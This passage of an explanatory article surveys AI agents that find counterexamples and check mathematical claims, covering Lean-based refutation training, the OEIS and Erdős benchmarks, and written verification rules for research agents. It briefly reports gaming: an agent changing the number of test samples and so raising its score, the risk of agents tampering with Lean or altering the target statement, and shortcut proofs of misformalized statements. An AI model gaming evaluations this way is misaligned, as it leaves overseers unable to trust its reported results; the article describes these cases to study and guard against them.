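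The agents also test conjectures before any referee sees them. One starting paper was about Wythoff Nim, a game in which two players take turns removing tokens from two piles, either any number from one pile or the same number from both. Whoever takes the last token wins. The paper proves that if one relabels finitely many positions as won or lost, the losing positions with large piles still follow the original pattern, shifted by whole numbers. Two agents tried to extend this result to a family of related games, and simulations refuted both extensions.

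Both agents repaired the claim. One gave up on the larger family and restricted the claim to the ordinary game, where the known theorem already held. It tested 406 alterations of that game and proposed a refinement. The other had instructions to record how each theorem it read builds on earlier ones, in what Kambhamettu and colleagues call a Theorem Evolution Graph. It noted the failure, followed citations to a 2009 paper in which the shifts are fractional, and proposed a formula that covers both results, which it then checked on random alterations.

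Kambhamettu and colleagues give no overall pass rate for the referees. In an experiment on the graph of theorems, the referee flagged none of nine conjectures as false when agents had the full graph, and four of 18 when the graph lacked descriptions of its links or had its links shuffled. These numbers are too small to establish much, since if the four flagged conjectures were distributed at random among all 27, there would be about a 17% chance that none fell in the group of nine. The experiment varied how agents generated conjectures and left the refereeing unchanged, so it doesn't measure how many false conjectures a referee lets through.

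*MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a better measure of that. MECA is a system of language-model agents that develops a conjecture together with "mechanisms", which are partial arguments for or against it. Each mechanism includes its assumptions, what it establishes and the remaining gap. For example, a mechanism might establish that two optimization steps end close together if both stay inside a certain region. The remaining gap would be to prove that they stay there.

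Agents that have spent hours building such arguments may come to favour the conclusion. MECA therefore gives the final challenge to an agent that receives the conjecture and its source material, but not the mechanisms or the discussion history. This agent looks for missing conditions, attempts a direct proof or counterexample, and tests a concrete or extreme case. Two further attempts, one to prove the conjecture and one to refute it, also start without the mechanisms.

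Long and colleagues then gave 100 finished conjectures to QED, a separate proof-writing system, with five hours for each. QED proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 unresolved. If QED's verdicts are right, at least 11% of these conjectures were false even though they had passed all of MECA's checks. But QED used the same language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write the arguments and to verify them.

Long and colleagues do not count the 11 as failures of construction, since a conjecture must be precise before anyone can refute it. That is reasonable if the aim is to give provers good problems. But in a test of the final challenge the 11 are misses, and there may be more among the 54 unresolved cases. Long and colleagues attribute 44 of those to technical difficulty, but six others lack an assumption that the conclusion needs, two are ambiguous, and two offer no clear way to begin.

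In a separate test, MECA tried to reconstruct the main results of 20 later papers from earlier literature. It scored 69.0 out of 100, while a simpler loop that drafts, audits and revises scored 48.0. The test compared whole systems, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the blind challenge.

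## Models and agents that disprove statements in Lean

QED's eleven refutations depend on the judgment of the language model that wrote them, whereas the Lean kernel checks refutations written in Lean. Finding a counterexample and writing the proof are still hard, and older symbolic tools help with only some claims.

Jasmin Blanchette and Tobias Nipkow published Nitpick in 2010 for the proof assistant Isabelle. It negates a claim, restricts the variables to small finite ranges and passes the resulting conditions to a solver. Plausible, a tool for Lean, draws random values for the variables and evaluates the claim on them. Both suit claims about short lists or small numbers.

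They do worse on higher-order claims, whose variables can stand for functions, sets or properties of sets. A domain of five elements has 32 subsets but about 4.3 billion possible properties of those subsets. Infinite domains are harder still. *Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the false claim that every continuous function is differentiable. The absolute value function |x| refutes it because it is continuous everywhere but not differentiable at 0. A random tester is unlikely to find this function, since the functions it draws are usually finite tables of values with a default for everything else. Even if it did, no finite number of evaluations could show that the function is continuous.

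A language model can immediately propose |x| as a counterexample because it appears in many textbooks. The model can also propose incorrect counterexamples, so Li and colleagues require a Lean proof with each one.

### Turning true theorems into false claims

Training a model to refute claims requires many false ones. The only dataset made for this purpose, CounterMath, has 1,216 problems, all written in prose. Li and colleagues instead generate candidate false claims from theorems that already have Lean proofs. Suppose a theorem states that, for every x, the hypotheses H₁(x) and H₂(x) imply the conclusion C(x). Deleting H₁ leaves a stronger claim, that H₂(x) alone implies C(x). If the theorem needed H₁, the stronger claim is false, and a counterexample is an x for which H₂(x) is true and C(x) is false.

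Any such x must also violate H₁. If H₁(x) were true, x would satisfy both hypotheses of the original theorem, so C(x) would be true, contradicting the choice of x.

Here is how this works for the theorem that every prime greater than 2 is odd, with the proofs left out:

```
theorem original (n : ℕ) (h₁ : 2 < n) (h₂ : Nat.Prime n) : Odd n
theorem target : ∃ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime n ∧ ¬ Odd n
theorem auxiliary : ∃ n : ℕ, ¬ (2 < n)
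```

Deleting h₁, the hypothesis that the number is greater than 2, turns the theorem into the claim that every prime is odd. The number 2 is a counterexample and, as the argument requires, it violates h₁. Deleting h₂, the hypothesis that the number is prime, instead gives the claim that every number greater than 2 is odd, which 4 refutes. One theorem can therefore produce several problems.

Li and colleagues train two small models together. One proposes a counterexample in prose, and the other tries to write Lean proofs of the target and the auxiliary statement using that counterexample. A verified proof of the target earns 0.8 and a verified proof of the auxiliary statement earns 0.2. If the second model proves whatever is true of the proposed number, the rewards are:

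| Proposed n | Prime and not odd? | Not greater than 2? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | no | no | 0 |
| 1 | no | yes | 0.2 |
| 2 | yes | yes | 1 |

With only the first reward, 9 and 1 would score equally badly, although 1 at least violates the deleted hypothesis. The second reward matters most on hard problems, where early attempts almost never find a full counterexample and the first reward alone would give the models nothing to learn from. The successful attempts, weighted by reward, become training data for the next round. On 3,000 held-out problems, models trained with both rewards succeeded on about 49% at the first attempt, compared with 43% for those trained with only the first.

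Li and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the method. The first is that a mutated claim may still be true. If the theorem about primes also assumed n > 1, deleting that assumption would leave a true theorem, because n > 2 already implies it. The program removes hypotheses that the original proof never uses, but a proof can use a hypothesis that the theorem doesn't need. So a candidate is known to be false only once Lean has verified a counterexample.

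The second weakness is that the Lean statements require only that some n exists. If the first model proposes 9, the second can prove the target with 2 instead, and the first model gets credit for a wrong answer. The proof is still valid, so this can't produce a false refutation, but it distorts the training. Li and colleagues report that their proof-writing model often ignored the example it was given.

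### Scores on three kinds of false statement

The mutation program turned 321,929 seed theorems into 575,039 candidate problems. About 61% of them came from a set based on the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. Many of the seed theorems were intermediate steps in proofs that language models had written. The models stopped improving about halfway through the data, and Li and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the data is redundant.

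They then tested the trained models on three tasks. The first is counterexample search, using CounterMath problems that another model translated into Lean. The other two use refutation to check AI output. If someone translates a correct theorem into Lean and the Lean version has a counterexample, the translation must be wrong. Similarly, a counterexample to an intermediate step in a proof attempt shows that the step can't be proved as stated.

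| Task | Problems | Solved by the best other model, one attempt | Solved by the trained models, one attempt | Relative gain | Solved by the trained models, nine attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample search | 1,058 | 127 | 222 | 74% | 302 |
| Checking reasoning steps | about 3,000 | 144 | 213 | 47% | 295 |
| Checking autoformalized statements | about 3,000 | 111 | 174 | 56% | 313 |

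Despite relative gains of 47% to 74%, the trained models solved only 21% of the search problems and about 7% and 6% of the other two sets on the first attempt. These percentages probably understate their ability because the test sets contain errors and some problems may have no counterexample, which is why Li and colleagues give counts instead of rates. The general-purpose models in the comparison, such as GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, date from early 2025, so the table doesn't show how a current model would do.

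Most of the gain seems to come from better proof writing. The two untrained models together solved 14.1% of the search problems at the first attempt. Training only the model that proposes counterexamples raised this to 15.2%, while training only the model that writes proofs raised it to 19.1%. But the proof-writing model can substitute its own example, so these numbers don't cleanly separate finding a counterexample from proving that it works.

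An earlier draft of the paper also contained an error that Lean could not have caught. One example was a theorem about integer sequences in which the given values force x(14) to equal x(13) + 103. The theorem states that if x(13) is not 420, then x(14) is not 523. Without the hypothesis about x(13), a counterexample is a sequence with x(14) = 523. The draft did not negate the conclusion, so its target was x(14) ≠ 523. It therefore labeled a sequence with x(14) = 0 as a correct answer, although that sequence does not refute the weakened theorem.

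A reader, Terry Ding, pointed out the mistake. Li and colleagues corrected the definition and the example but do not say whether the faulty target also affected the training data or the scores. The example came from their validation set, so this is a real possibility.

### Open conjectures about integer sequences

A mutated claim is an altered version of a true theorem, which gives a hint about where to look for a counterexample. Open conjectures come without that hint, and nobody knows in advance which of them are false. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) contains thousands of open conjectures. Its contributors submit sequences, such as the number of divisors of n, and often add conjectures about them.

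In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built a test set from this source. They started with 2,649 open conjectures and had the company's Gemini model select 500 that looked interesting but weren't famous. A Gemini-based agent then translated them into Lean, and 492 remained after technical exclusions.

AlphaProof Nexus has a small refutation loop inside its proof search. A language model drafts a Lean proof with gaps and can send each gap to AlphaProof, a specialized prover, which proves it, disproves it or reports failure. A disproof means that the draft depends on a false intermediate claim. The system adds this to the model's next prompt so that the model can change its plan. The system resolved 44 of the 492 conjectures.

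At Epoch AI, an organization that measures AI progress, Adamczewski (2026, *OEIS Open*) gave the same 492 statements to general-purpose models. Each agent had a command line, a text editor, Lean with its mathematical library, the computer algebra system SageMath, and Python, so it could search for counterexamples numerically before writing a proof. It could submit a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation, and worked until it succeeded, spent $50, or reached 72 hours. The spending limit was $200 on OEIS Open Lite, a random subset of 100 conjectures.

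| Model | All 492 conjectures, $50 each | Lite set of 100, $200 each |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | not run | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not run | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | 36% to 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | 36% to 41% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 28% to 29% |

The ranges cover three versions of the agent. Adding 476,000 mathematics papers or using a more elaborate agent program made no real difference, but each tenfold increase in spending raised the share of resolved conjectures by about ten percentage points.

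An agent that controls its own computer could tamper with its copy of Lean or change the statement it is supposed to prove. Adamczewski therefore took only the proof's source text from the agent and compiled it on a separate, clean installation. A program called SafeVerify then ran the proof through a fresh kernel, checked that the statement was unchanged and allowed only Lean's three standard axioms. A second checker, Comparator, later rejected Opus 4.8's solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two solutions that SafeVerify had rejected only for lack of computing resources. Together, these changes lowered the model's total from 147 to 144.

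Nearly half of the resolutions on the Lite set were disproofs. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each disproved 18 or 19 conjectures per run, and Gemini 3.5 Flash disproved 14 or 15.

### A disproof that takes a few fractions

One of the disproofs concerns a conjecture that Zhi-Wei Sun proposed in 2015 about the sum of 1/(d + k)^s over all the divisors d of n, where k and s are positive integers. He conjectured that, for any fixed k and s, the sum is never a whole number and different values of n always give sums with different fractional parts.

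The agent found a counterexample with k = 31 and s = 1, where n = 5 and n = 1,829 give the same sum. The divisors of 5 are 1 and 5, so its sum is

1/32 + 1/36 = 17/288.

Since 1,829 = 31 × 59, its divisors are 1, 31, 59 and 1,829, and its sum is

1/32 + 1/62 + 1/90 + 1/1,860.

With the common denominator 5,580, the last three fractions are 90/5,580, 62/5,580 and 3/5,580. They add up to 155/5,580, or 1/36. Both sums are therefore 17/288.

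The run cost about $25. The counterexample refutes the claim that the conjecture holds for every k, but the OEIS entry concerns k = 1, where the conjecture may still be true.

Other counterexamples are too large to find by testing small cases in order. In 2019 Amiram Eldar and Thomas Ordowski considered the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/(n − 2), written as a fraction in lowest terms. They conjectured that, for n > 2, the number n divides the difference between the numerator and the denominator exactly when n is prime. The agent showed that this fails for n = 283,686,649, which is 16,843². The number 16,843 is a Wolstenholme prime, a rare kind of prime for which sums of this type are divisible by an unusually high power of the prime. Number theory therefore gives a direct route to a case that a simple search would reach only after more than 283 million others.

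### When a disproof is suspiciously easy

People who propose conjectures about sequences usually test them on many terms first. If an agent then easily refutes one with a very small number, the conjecture may be false, or the Lean statement may misformalize it by including a case the conjecture's author never intended.

Contributors to the OEIS soon found disproofs that refuted the Lean version of a conjecture but not the published one. Adamczewski's *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (2026) is a discussion on SeqFan, a mailing list for people interested in integer sequences. There, D. S. McNeil pointed to a conjecture that a certain sequence a(n) is defined for every positive n. The Lean version covered all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and the agent refuted it with n = 0. A model's later English summary of the disproof included a note that it didn't refute the published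 conjecture.

Antti Karttunen found a different problem in the disproof of his 2024 conjecture about the sequence A379240. The disproof used another sequence in place of one in the conjecture. The kernel had correctly accepted both disproofs, but each refuted a statement that differed from the actual conjecture.

A faulty translation can also make a conjecture trivially true. Scott Shannon and Neil Sloane proposed a formula for the largest number of regions that n regular pentagrams whose centers and sizes may vary can create in the plane. The Lean version replaced each arrangement of pentagrams with a number C and defined its number of regions as the smaller of C and the conjectured maximum. No arrangement could then exceed the conjectured maximum, so the resulting proof uses no geometry.

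To guard against misformalization, Tsoukalas and colleagues required their agent to prove "test lemmas" before attempting a conjecture. These lemmas confirm that the Lean definition of the sequence gives the correct first few terms. They catch many wrong definitions, but they don't show whether a conjecture was meant to include n = 0, and the pentagram formula would also give the correct terms.

Adamczewski suggests being skeptical of any conjecture resolved for less than $5. His paper lists rounded costs for the 100 most expensive of the 153 conjectures that Opus 4.8 resolved on the full set or Fable 5 resolved on the Lite set. By those figures, 68 of the 153 cost less than $5 to resolve.

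The cheapest resolutions also seem to be mostly disproofs. Only 24 of the 100 most expensive were disproofs, so if nearly half of all 153 were, as in the Lite runs, more than 40 of the 53 cheapest must have been. Some of those conjectures may actually be false and easy to refute, but misformalizations would produce the same pattern.

The $5 rule is only a rough guide. Adamczewski told the mailing list that the disproof of Karttunen's conjecture had cost less than $1, but his paper lists $6, presumably from another run. The empty pentagram proof cost about $10. A run on a faulty statement can cost a lot before the model finds the shortcut.

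A person therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) call this semantic review in *From Solvers to Research* and distinguish it from the kernel's check of the proof. Tsoukalas and colleagues reviewed their 44 resolved conjectures by hand and found that all were correctly formalized and had not been proved before. Adamczewski takes this to mean that people reviewed every conjecture the system resolved and found no misformalizations. But the original wording would also fit a review that began with more than 44 conjectures and removed the faulty ones, so the 44 can't be used to estimate how many of the 492 statements are misformalized.

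Adamczewski did not review the statements again. He therefore compares an unreviewed count of 147 resolutions with an earlier, reviewed count of 44, which may exaggerate the improvement. He argues that misformalizations are unlikely to favor one model strongly over another. This argument supports using the benchmark to rank models, but not treating all 147 results as settled mathematics.

### Repairing the statement and trying again

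A surprising result can also help people correct a statement. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran their system on Lean versions of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and two of these turned out to depend on the meaning of "density". The natural density of a set of whole numbers is the limit, as N grows, of the share of numbers up to N that belong to the set. If the share keeps swinging between 20% and 40%, the set has no natural density, but it still has a lower density of 20% and an upper density of 40%.

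One of the two, problem 741(i), concerns a set A whose sums of two elements have positive density. It asks whether one can always split A into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density. The original Lean version used natural density. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that the system disproved that version and then proved the version with upper density, while the version with lower density is still open.

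Something similar happened with a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. The problem asks whether two families of functions are the same. The system first solved a version for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search then suggested a counterexample to the intended version. The researchers stated in Lean that this example refutes the conjecture, and the system proved the statement, which removed the doubt about rounding in the search's floating-point arithmetic.

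### Lower yields on harder problems

Most of the OEIS conjectures had probably received little attention before the agents tried them. Adamczewski and Thomas Bloom wanted to know how models would do on problems that mathematicians care about. Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, selected 68 of its 652 open problems, choosing ones whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Fifty of the Lean statements came from an existing library, and Bloom reviewed the other 18, which were translated automatically.

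Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had resolved 43% and 44% of the OEIS Lite set with a smaller budget.

Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of one resolution at about $10,000, including failed attempts. On the full OEIS set, the same calculation for Opus 4.8 gives about $130, even if every failed attempt used its full $50. The two figures come from different models, but the newer, stronger model worked on the harder set.

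One of Astra's two results is a proof, and the other is a disproof of problem 74, which is about coloring the vertices of a graph so that no edge joins two vertices of the same color. Bipartite graphs need only two colors. Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi asked about infinite graphs that are nearly bipartite, meaning that any part with n vertices becomes bipartite after deleting at most f(n) of its edges. They suspected that, however slowly f(n) grows towards infinity, some such graph needs infinitely many colors.

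The counterexample is a function f that grows so slowly that every such graph needs at most three colors. Like the refutation of Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances, this one needs a general proof. The proof deletes a few edges at a time to remove longer and longer odd cycles, until the remaining graph is bipartite and two colors are enough. It then restores the edges in stages and uses the third color only in controlled places.

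Astra also disproved problem 1, which Erdős first posed in 1931, but this doesn't count towards its score. The problem concerns sets of n whole numbers between 1 and N in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of two from 1 to 2^(n−1) form such a set. Erdős conjectured that N must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra proved that for any fraction, however small, there are such sets where N is less than that fraction of 2^n.

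That attempt cost $405. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices during the test, so Adamczewski and Bloom calculated its spending at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Astra therefore worked with nearly twice the intended budget. When the real prices became known, Adamczewski and Bloom excluded every resolution that had cost more than $300, which removed only this one.

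Further attempts used larger budgets and different agent settings. Astra disproved problem 74 in all six of its attempts, once for only $47, and proved two more conjectures, each in one of three attempts. This brought the total proved or disproved to five of the 68, at a cost of more than $220,000 across all attempts. On 56 of the other 63 conjectures, Astra completed two to five attempts each (172 in total) without finding a proof or a disproof.

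## Written rules that make research agents check their own claims

In the tests on open conjectures, a clean installation of Lean was used to check whether an agent had succeeded. Most research has no such check. An agent that derives a formula, turns it into code and runs the experiments usually also decides when the result is ready to report. A simple remedy is to give the agent written rules for checking its work, much as a laboratory gives a new student a list of procedures.

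*The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of such rules from the Zuse Institute Berlin. The rules work with ordinary coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, which can edit files and run programs. The researcher puts a question, notes and any existing code in a folder, and the agent reads a file of instructions at the start of every session. It then works alone for hours, in one case for more than twenty, and keeps a report and a to-do list.

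The to-do list is there because a language model can hold only a limited amount of text at once. When a session outgrows that limit, the agent condenses its history and may lose the record of which claims it never checked. The rules require it to add unverified claims to the list and reread the list when it starts again.

### Rules written after failures

The file contains ten general rules, which Zimmer and colleagues call commandments, and a few more for mathematics and for heavy computing. They wrote each of the ten after watching an agent go wrong, and they worded it so that a reader can tell whether the agent obeyed. "Be rigorous" would not qualify, but "change exactly one variable per experiment" does. Four rules bear most directly on refutation:

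| Rule | What the agent must do | Reason for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Verify before claiming | Assume the claim is wrong, write a script that tries edge cases, random inputs and possible counterexamples, and grade the claim as verified, partially verified or unverified | Derivations contained errors, but the results looked plausible |
| Counterexamples first (mathematics only) | Before attempting a proof, try random inputs, boundary cases and every small instance | A search exposes a false claim faster than a failed proof does |
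| Evaluate in tiers | Run for seconds to see whether the code works, for minutes to look for a signal, and then in full; draw conclusions only from the full run | Full tests after every small change waste time, and toy examples can make a good idea look bad |
| Never manipulate evaluation | Leave the metrics, test sets, fixed settings and problem definition alone | An agent changed the number of test samples to save time, which also happened to improve its score |

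The rules on counterexamples and tiers don't conflict, because they apply to different kinds of claim. Under the counterexample rule, one small case can refute a claim. A formula that is supposed to hold for every n is false if it fails at n = 4. The tier rule forbids conclusions from small runs. It applies to claims such as that a method improves large language models, which may be true even if the method does nothing for small ones. In a case study on shrinking language models, several extensions of a method showed no benefit on small models but improved models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters by 7 to 11%.

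Another rule guards against false refutations by requiring the agent to treat a crash as a bug until it has looked for the cause. In a related case study, an agent was storing a language model's weights at lower precision. One variant looked useless because its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 437. The agent investigated and found that its code computed scaling factors from the original weights instead of the corrected ones. Fixing the bug reduced the perplexity to 9.22. The agent had tested its main formulas on small matrices before the benchmarks began, and every test had passed. The bug showed up only on a full model.

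### A missing factor of two

Zimmer and colleagues give a missing factor of two as an example of an error that a script catches at once. Suppose an agent wants the number of pairs among n objects. It reasons that each of the n objects can pair with n − 1 others, so there are n(n − 1) pairs. For n = 4, the formula gives 12. A script that lists the pairs of a, b, c and d finds ab, ac, ad, bc, bd and cd, which is six:

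```
from itertools import combinations
n = 4
print(n * (n - 1))                           # 12
print(len(list(combinations(range(n), 2))))  # 6
```

The reasoning counted every pair twice, once from each end. The repaired formula is n(n − 1)/2.

The test cases matter even here, because both formulas give 0 at n = 0 and n = 1, and a script that tried only these edge cases would pass the wrong formula. The script must also count the right things. If the agent had thought of ab and ba as different pairs, it might have written `permutations` instead of `combinations`. The script would then have printed 12 twice, and the agent would have graded the wrong formula as verified.

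Checking small cases also misses errors that appear only in larger ones. Suppose n points on a circle are all joined to each other by straight lines, with no three lines crossing at the same point inside the circle. For n from 1 to 5, the lines divide the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, which suggests the formula 2^(n−1). An agent that checked every case up to n = 5 would not find the error, because six points give 31 regions instead of 32.

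Such a script compares only final values, so it can also pass a correct formula with a faulty derivation. This does harm if the agent later reuses a step from that derivation.

### A reversed bound in an optimization solver

One of the three mathematical case studies follows a false claim through to its repair. The claim concerns Boscia, a solver for optimization problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Such solvers split a problem into many subproblems and discard those that cannot improve on the best solution found so far. Boscia also fixes single variables. At each point in the search, it uses a limit equal to the best known value minus the value at the current point, plus an allowance because the current point may not be the exact minimum. If moving a variable away from its bound would raise the value by more than this limit, any better solution must keep the variable at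 that bound, so Boscia can fix it there.

The agent extended this idea from single variables to sets. Suppose two yes-or-no variables are both 0, and switching them on would use 3 and 4 units of a budget of 5. Either one can change, but together they would use 7, so the solver may add the condition that at most one of them is 1. The agent wrote a proof of the general version, including a matching condition that at least a certain number of the variables now at their upper bound must stay there.

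Before building the derivation into the solver, the agent ran 2,387 symbolic checks and another 487 checks that covered every feasible point of some small instances. The checks revealed that the derivation had the bound in the "at least" condition the wrong way round.

An invented example shows the effect of such a mistake. Three variables are all 1, switching any of them off costs 3, and the budget is 7. Switching off two costs 6 and switching off three costs 9, so at least one must stay on. The mistake could be to require at least two to stay on, by confusing the number that can be switched off with the number that must stay on. Seven of the eight combinations are within the budget, but the wrong condition excludes the three with exactly one variable on. If the best solution is one of those three, the solver reports a worse one as optimal.

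With the bound corrected, the agent added the conditions to Boscia and ran it on 33 test problems. The solver found the same optimal value with and without the conditions on every problem. The practical gain was small. The best case needed 103 subproblems instead of 127, most problems showed no reduction, and on one the extra work made the solver 26 times slower.

The same agent wrote both the derivation and the tests, so the check was not strictly independent. It worked because enumeration does not rely on the derivation. The script lists the feasible points and looks for one that the derived condition wrongly excludes. The comparison on 33 problems has a similar advantage, because Boscia without the new conditions does not use the new theorem.

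### A narrower theorem and a larger count

The case study on the Frank-Wolfe algorithm began with a wider goal than the final proof covers. The algorithm minimizes a convex function over a convex set. At each step it moves towards the point of the set that minimizes a linear approximation of the function. For sets with a certain kind of roundness, measured by a number p > 2, earlier work had proved that the error after T steps is at most a constant times 1/T^(p/(p−1)). For p = 3 the exponent is 3/2. The open question was whether the algorithm can be that slow, and answering it requires a worst-case example.

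The agent first tried to extend a construction for p = 2 that builds a set out of overlapping balls. It found no counterpart for larger p and recorded the failure. It then followed the algorithm step by step on one example, derived formulas for the steps and checked each one numerically. The steps alternated in sign and settled onto a curve, which suggested a proof. More than 30 high-precision checks accompanied the proof, and the computed constants matched the derived ones to within 0.2%. The experiments also showed that the alternation sometimes breaks down when p is between 2 and 3, so the theorem covers only p ≥ 3.

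No check refuted the conjectured rate. The numerical evidence also supports it between 2 and 3, where the argument doesn't work. The 0.2% agreement rules out a missing factor of two in a constant, but not an error of 0.1%.

The remaining mathematical case study shows that random testing can be badly misleading. It concerns an electrical network of seven nodes, each connected to every other by a line. The number of possible operating states depends on 21 settings, one per line, and nobody knows the maximum. The agent rebuilt a published method for counting the states and confirmed that it reproduced the published results. It then tried 1.4 million random combinations of settings and found at most 120 states for any combination.

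A directed search, which changed the best settings found so far step by step, reached 192 states. A conjecture that 120 is the maximum would still have passed 1.4 million random tests. By the 3/N rule, those tests showed only that settings with more than 120 states are probably rarer than about two in a million. When the agent slightly changed the settings that gave 192, the count stayed the same, so the result does not depend on a single exact point.

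### Four gates for economic theory

Economists rarely formalize their models in Lean, so *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) assembles other checks for them. Koren tried three ways of working on the same open problem, all with Claude Opus 4.8. The problem concerns course grades, which reflect both the student's ability and the course's leniency. When students pick courses or instructors give grades, they affect how accurately anyone can compare transcripts. Koren asked for payments or other rewards that would make students and instructors take this effect into account.

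In the simplest setup, one model wrote a complete proof under a strict writing standard, without code or a second opinion. In another, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, tried to refute Claude's proposals, while Koren judged the objections and simulations tested the results. The most elaborate setup had separate agents for literature, proofs and code, and a reviewer that could reject their work.

Codex refuted three claims that Claude had made and Koren had believed. One was that the payments to instructors could always add up to zero, so the university would need no subsidy. In the proposed scheme, instructor c receives −β log(s_c) + h_c, where s_c is the course's share of all enrolments, β is a positive constant, and h_c may depend only on how the other instructors grade. Codex ruled out a balanced budget for any number of instructors by differentiating with respect to every instructor's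 grades.

For two instructors, four cases are enough. If the payments always cancel, then

β log(s₁s₂) = h₁ + h₂,

where h₁ depends only on instructor 2 and h₂ only on instructor 1. Let each instructor grade either strictly or leniently. Add up the right side over the two cases in which they grade alike, and then over the two cases in which they differ. Both sums contain the same four terms, so they are equal, and the left side must behave in the same way. When the instructors grade alike, each course attracts half the students and s₁s₂ = 1/4. When they differ, the lenient course attracts more, say three quarters, and s₁s₂ = 3/16. So 2β log(1/4) would have to equal 2β log(3/16), which is impossible.

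Codex also found a counterexample to a claim about incentives, using two students and two courses. Claude had stated that the claim held in every sample, but it holds only on average. The third error was a claim that a special construction was needed to get a property that the standard method already had.

The reviewer in the multi-agent project rejected an entire scheme for rewarding honest grading because each grader's score was statistically independent of what that grader knew. In a test, a grader who always reported the same value outscored an honest one, −1.130 to −1.348.

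From these runs Koren derives four gates. Every claim on which a paper depends must pass all of them, starting with the cheapest:

| Gate | What has to happen | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Self-discipline | The proof states its claim first, justifies every step and marks every gap | A model cannot mark a gap that it has not noticed |
| Adversarial | A separate model attacks the exact statement and proof, and a person judges each objection | The attacker misses errors and raises false objections |
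| Numerical | An independent program checks everything that can be computed | The error lies outside the tested cases |
| Reviewer | A reviewer approves, approves with flags or rejects, and saves the verdict in a file | The reviewer shares a misunderstanding with the writer |

Koren treats every objection from Codex as "a lead, not a verdict". Many objections were about harmless conventions or generality the results didn't need, so a loop that automatically accepted every objection would have rejected sound results. He published the transcripts but did not count how many objections were right.

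One model working without checks produced the most finished-looking of the three documents, but Koren calls it the least trustworthy. It contained no numerical checks. He most trusts the multi-agent project, which looked the roughest because it included an appendix of unproved steps.

This ranking reflects how much checking each document received. Nobody counted the false claims left in each, and Koren warns at the start of the paper that its mathematics is unverified. In his experiment, the single pass produced the correct result that its payments would run a deficit, while the pair started with the false claim about a balanced budget. This is the claim he writes that a single confident pass would have published. The two worked on different payment schemes and each ran only once, so the experiment doesn't show that either setup reasons better. The safe conclusion is that a document's polish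 is no evidence that anyone checked it.

### Fixing the claim before the tools run

A script, like a misformalized Lean statement, can test a claim that the researcher never made. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) presents skill files meant to expose such mismatches. A skill file is a set of instructions with embedded scripts that an agent loads for a particular job. The one for mathematics requires the agent to copy out the claims word for word and freeze the list before running any tool. The agent must then write a separate formulation for each tool from the frozen list, never from another tool's code. It must also translate each piece of code back into plain language, which helps a reader notice if, for example, a program tested an identity only for a = 2 and b = 3.

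People make decisions at four points. They state the claims and the conditions for accepting them, review how the agent interpreted any ambiguous wording, decide what to do about mismatches, and accept or reject the final verdicts. In a separate audit, the auditor looks for the mismatches, partly by changing one assumption or number at a time and rerunning the check. If the check still passes when it should fail, it never used that assumption or number. This test resembles Afrasyab's use of deliberately damaged checking programs.

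Eigner and colleagues tried the mathematical tools on two short claims. One was that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n. The other was that the largest value of x·e^(−x), for x from 0 upward, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or 0.36788..., so the second claim is false if 0.37 is an exact value and true if it is a rounded one. The agent didn't choose between these readings but tested both:

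| Claim | Wolfram Language | MATLAB | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 divides n³ − n | proved | proved, with one step outside the tool | proved |
| The maximum is exactly 0.37 | refuted | inconclusive | refuted |
| The maximum rounds to 0.37 | proved | inconclusive | proved |

The MATLAB result for n³ − n shows why the translation back into plain language is useful. MATLAB could not prove the claim directly, so the agent wrote n as 6k + r, where r is the remainder from 0 to 5, and expanded:

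(6k + r)³ − (6k + r) = 216k³ + 108rk² + (18r² − 6)k + (r³ − r).

The first three coefficients are always divisible by 6, and r³ − r takes the values 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120. This proves the claim for every n, but MATLAB checked only the divisibility. A code comment stated that the six remainders cover all whole numbers. That is obviously true, but a false comment would also have gone unchecked. The agent marked the translation as only a partial match.

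MATLAB found the correct location and value of the maximum, 1/e, but could not prove that the function never exceeds that value. The agent reported the result as inconclusive.

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the formulations for all three tools, so the same misreading could be in all three. Eigner and colleagues acknowledge this and cite a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programs from separate developers tended to fail on the same inputs. They did not run the audit on the example and do not present the run as an evaluation. The run shows that the procedure can be carried out on easy claims, but it does not measure how often the procedure would catch an error on hard ones.

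### Separate grades for reasoning and computation

Under the Berlin rules, an agent gives each claim one grade. "Partially verified" could mean that someone checked the reasoning but not the computation, or the reverse. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, propose two separate scales for research in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression:

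| Level | Analytical reasoning (A) | Numerical work (N) |
|---|---|---|
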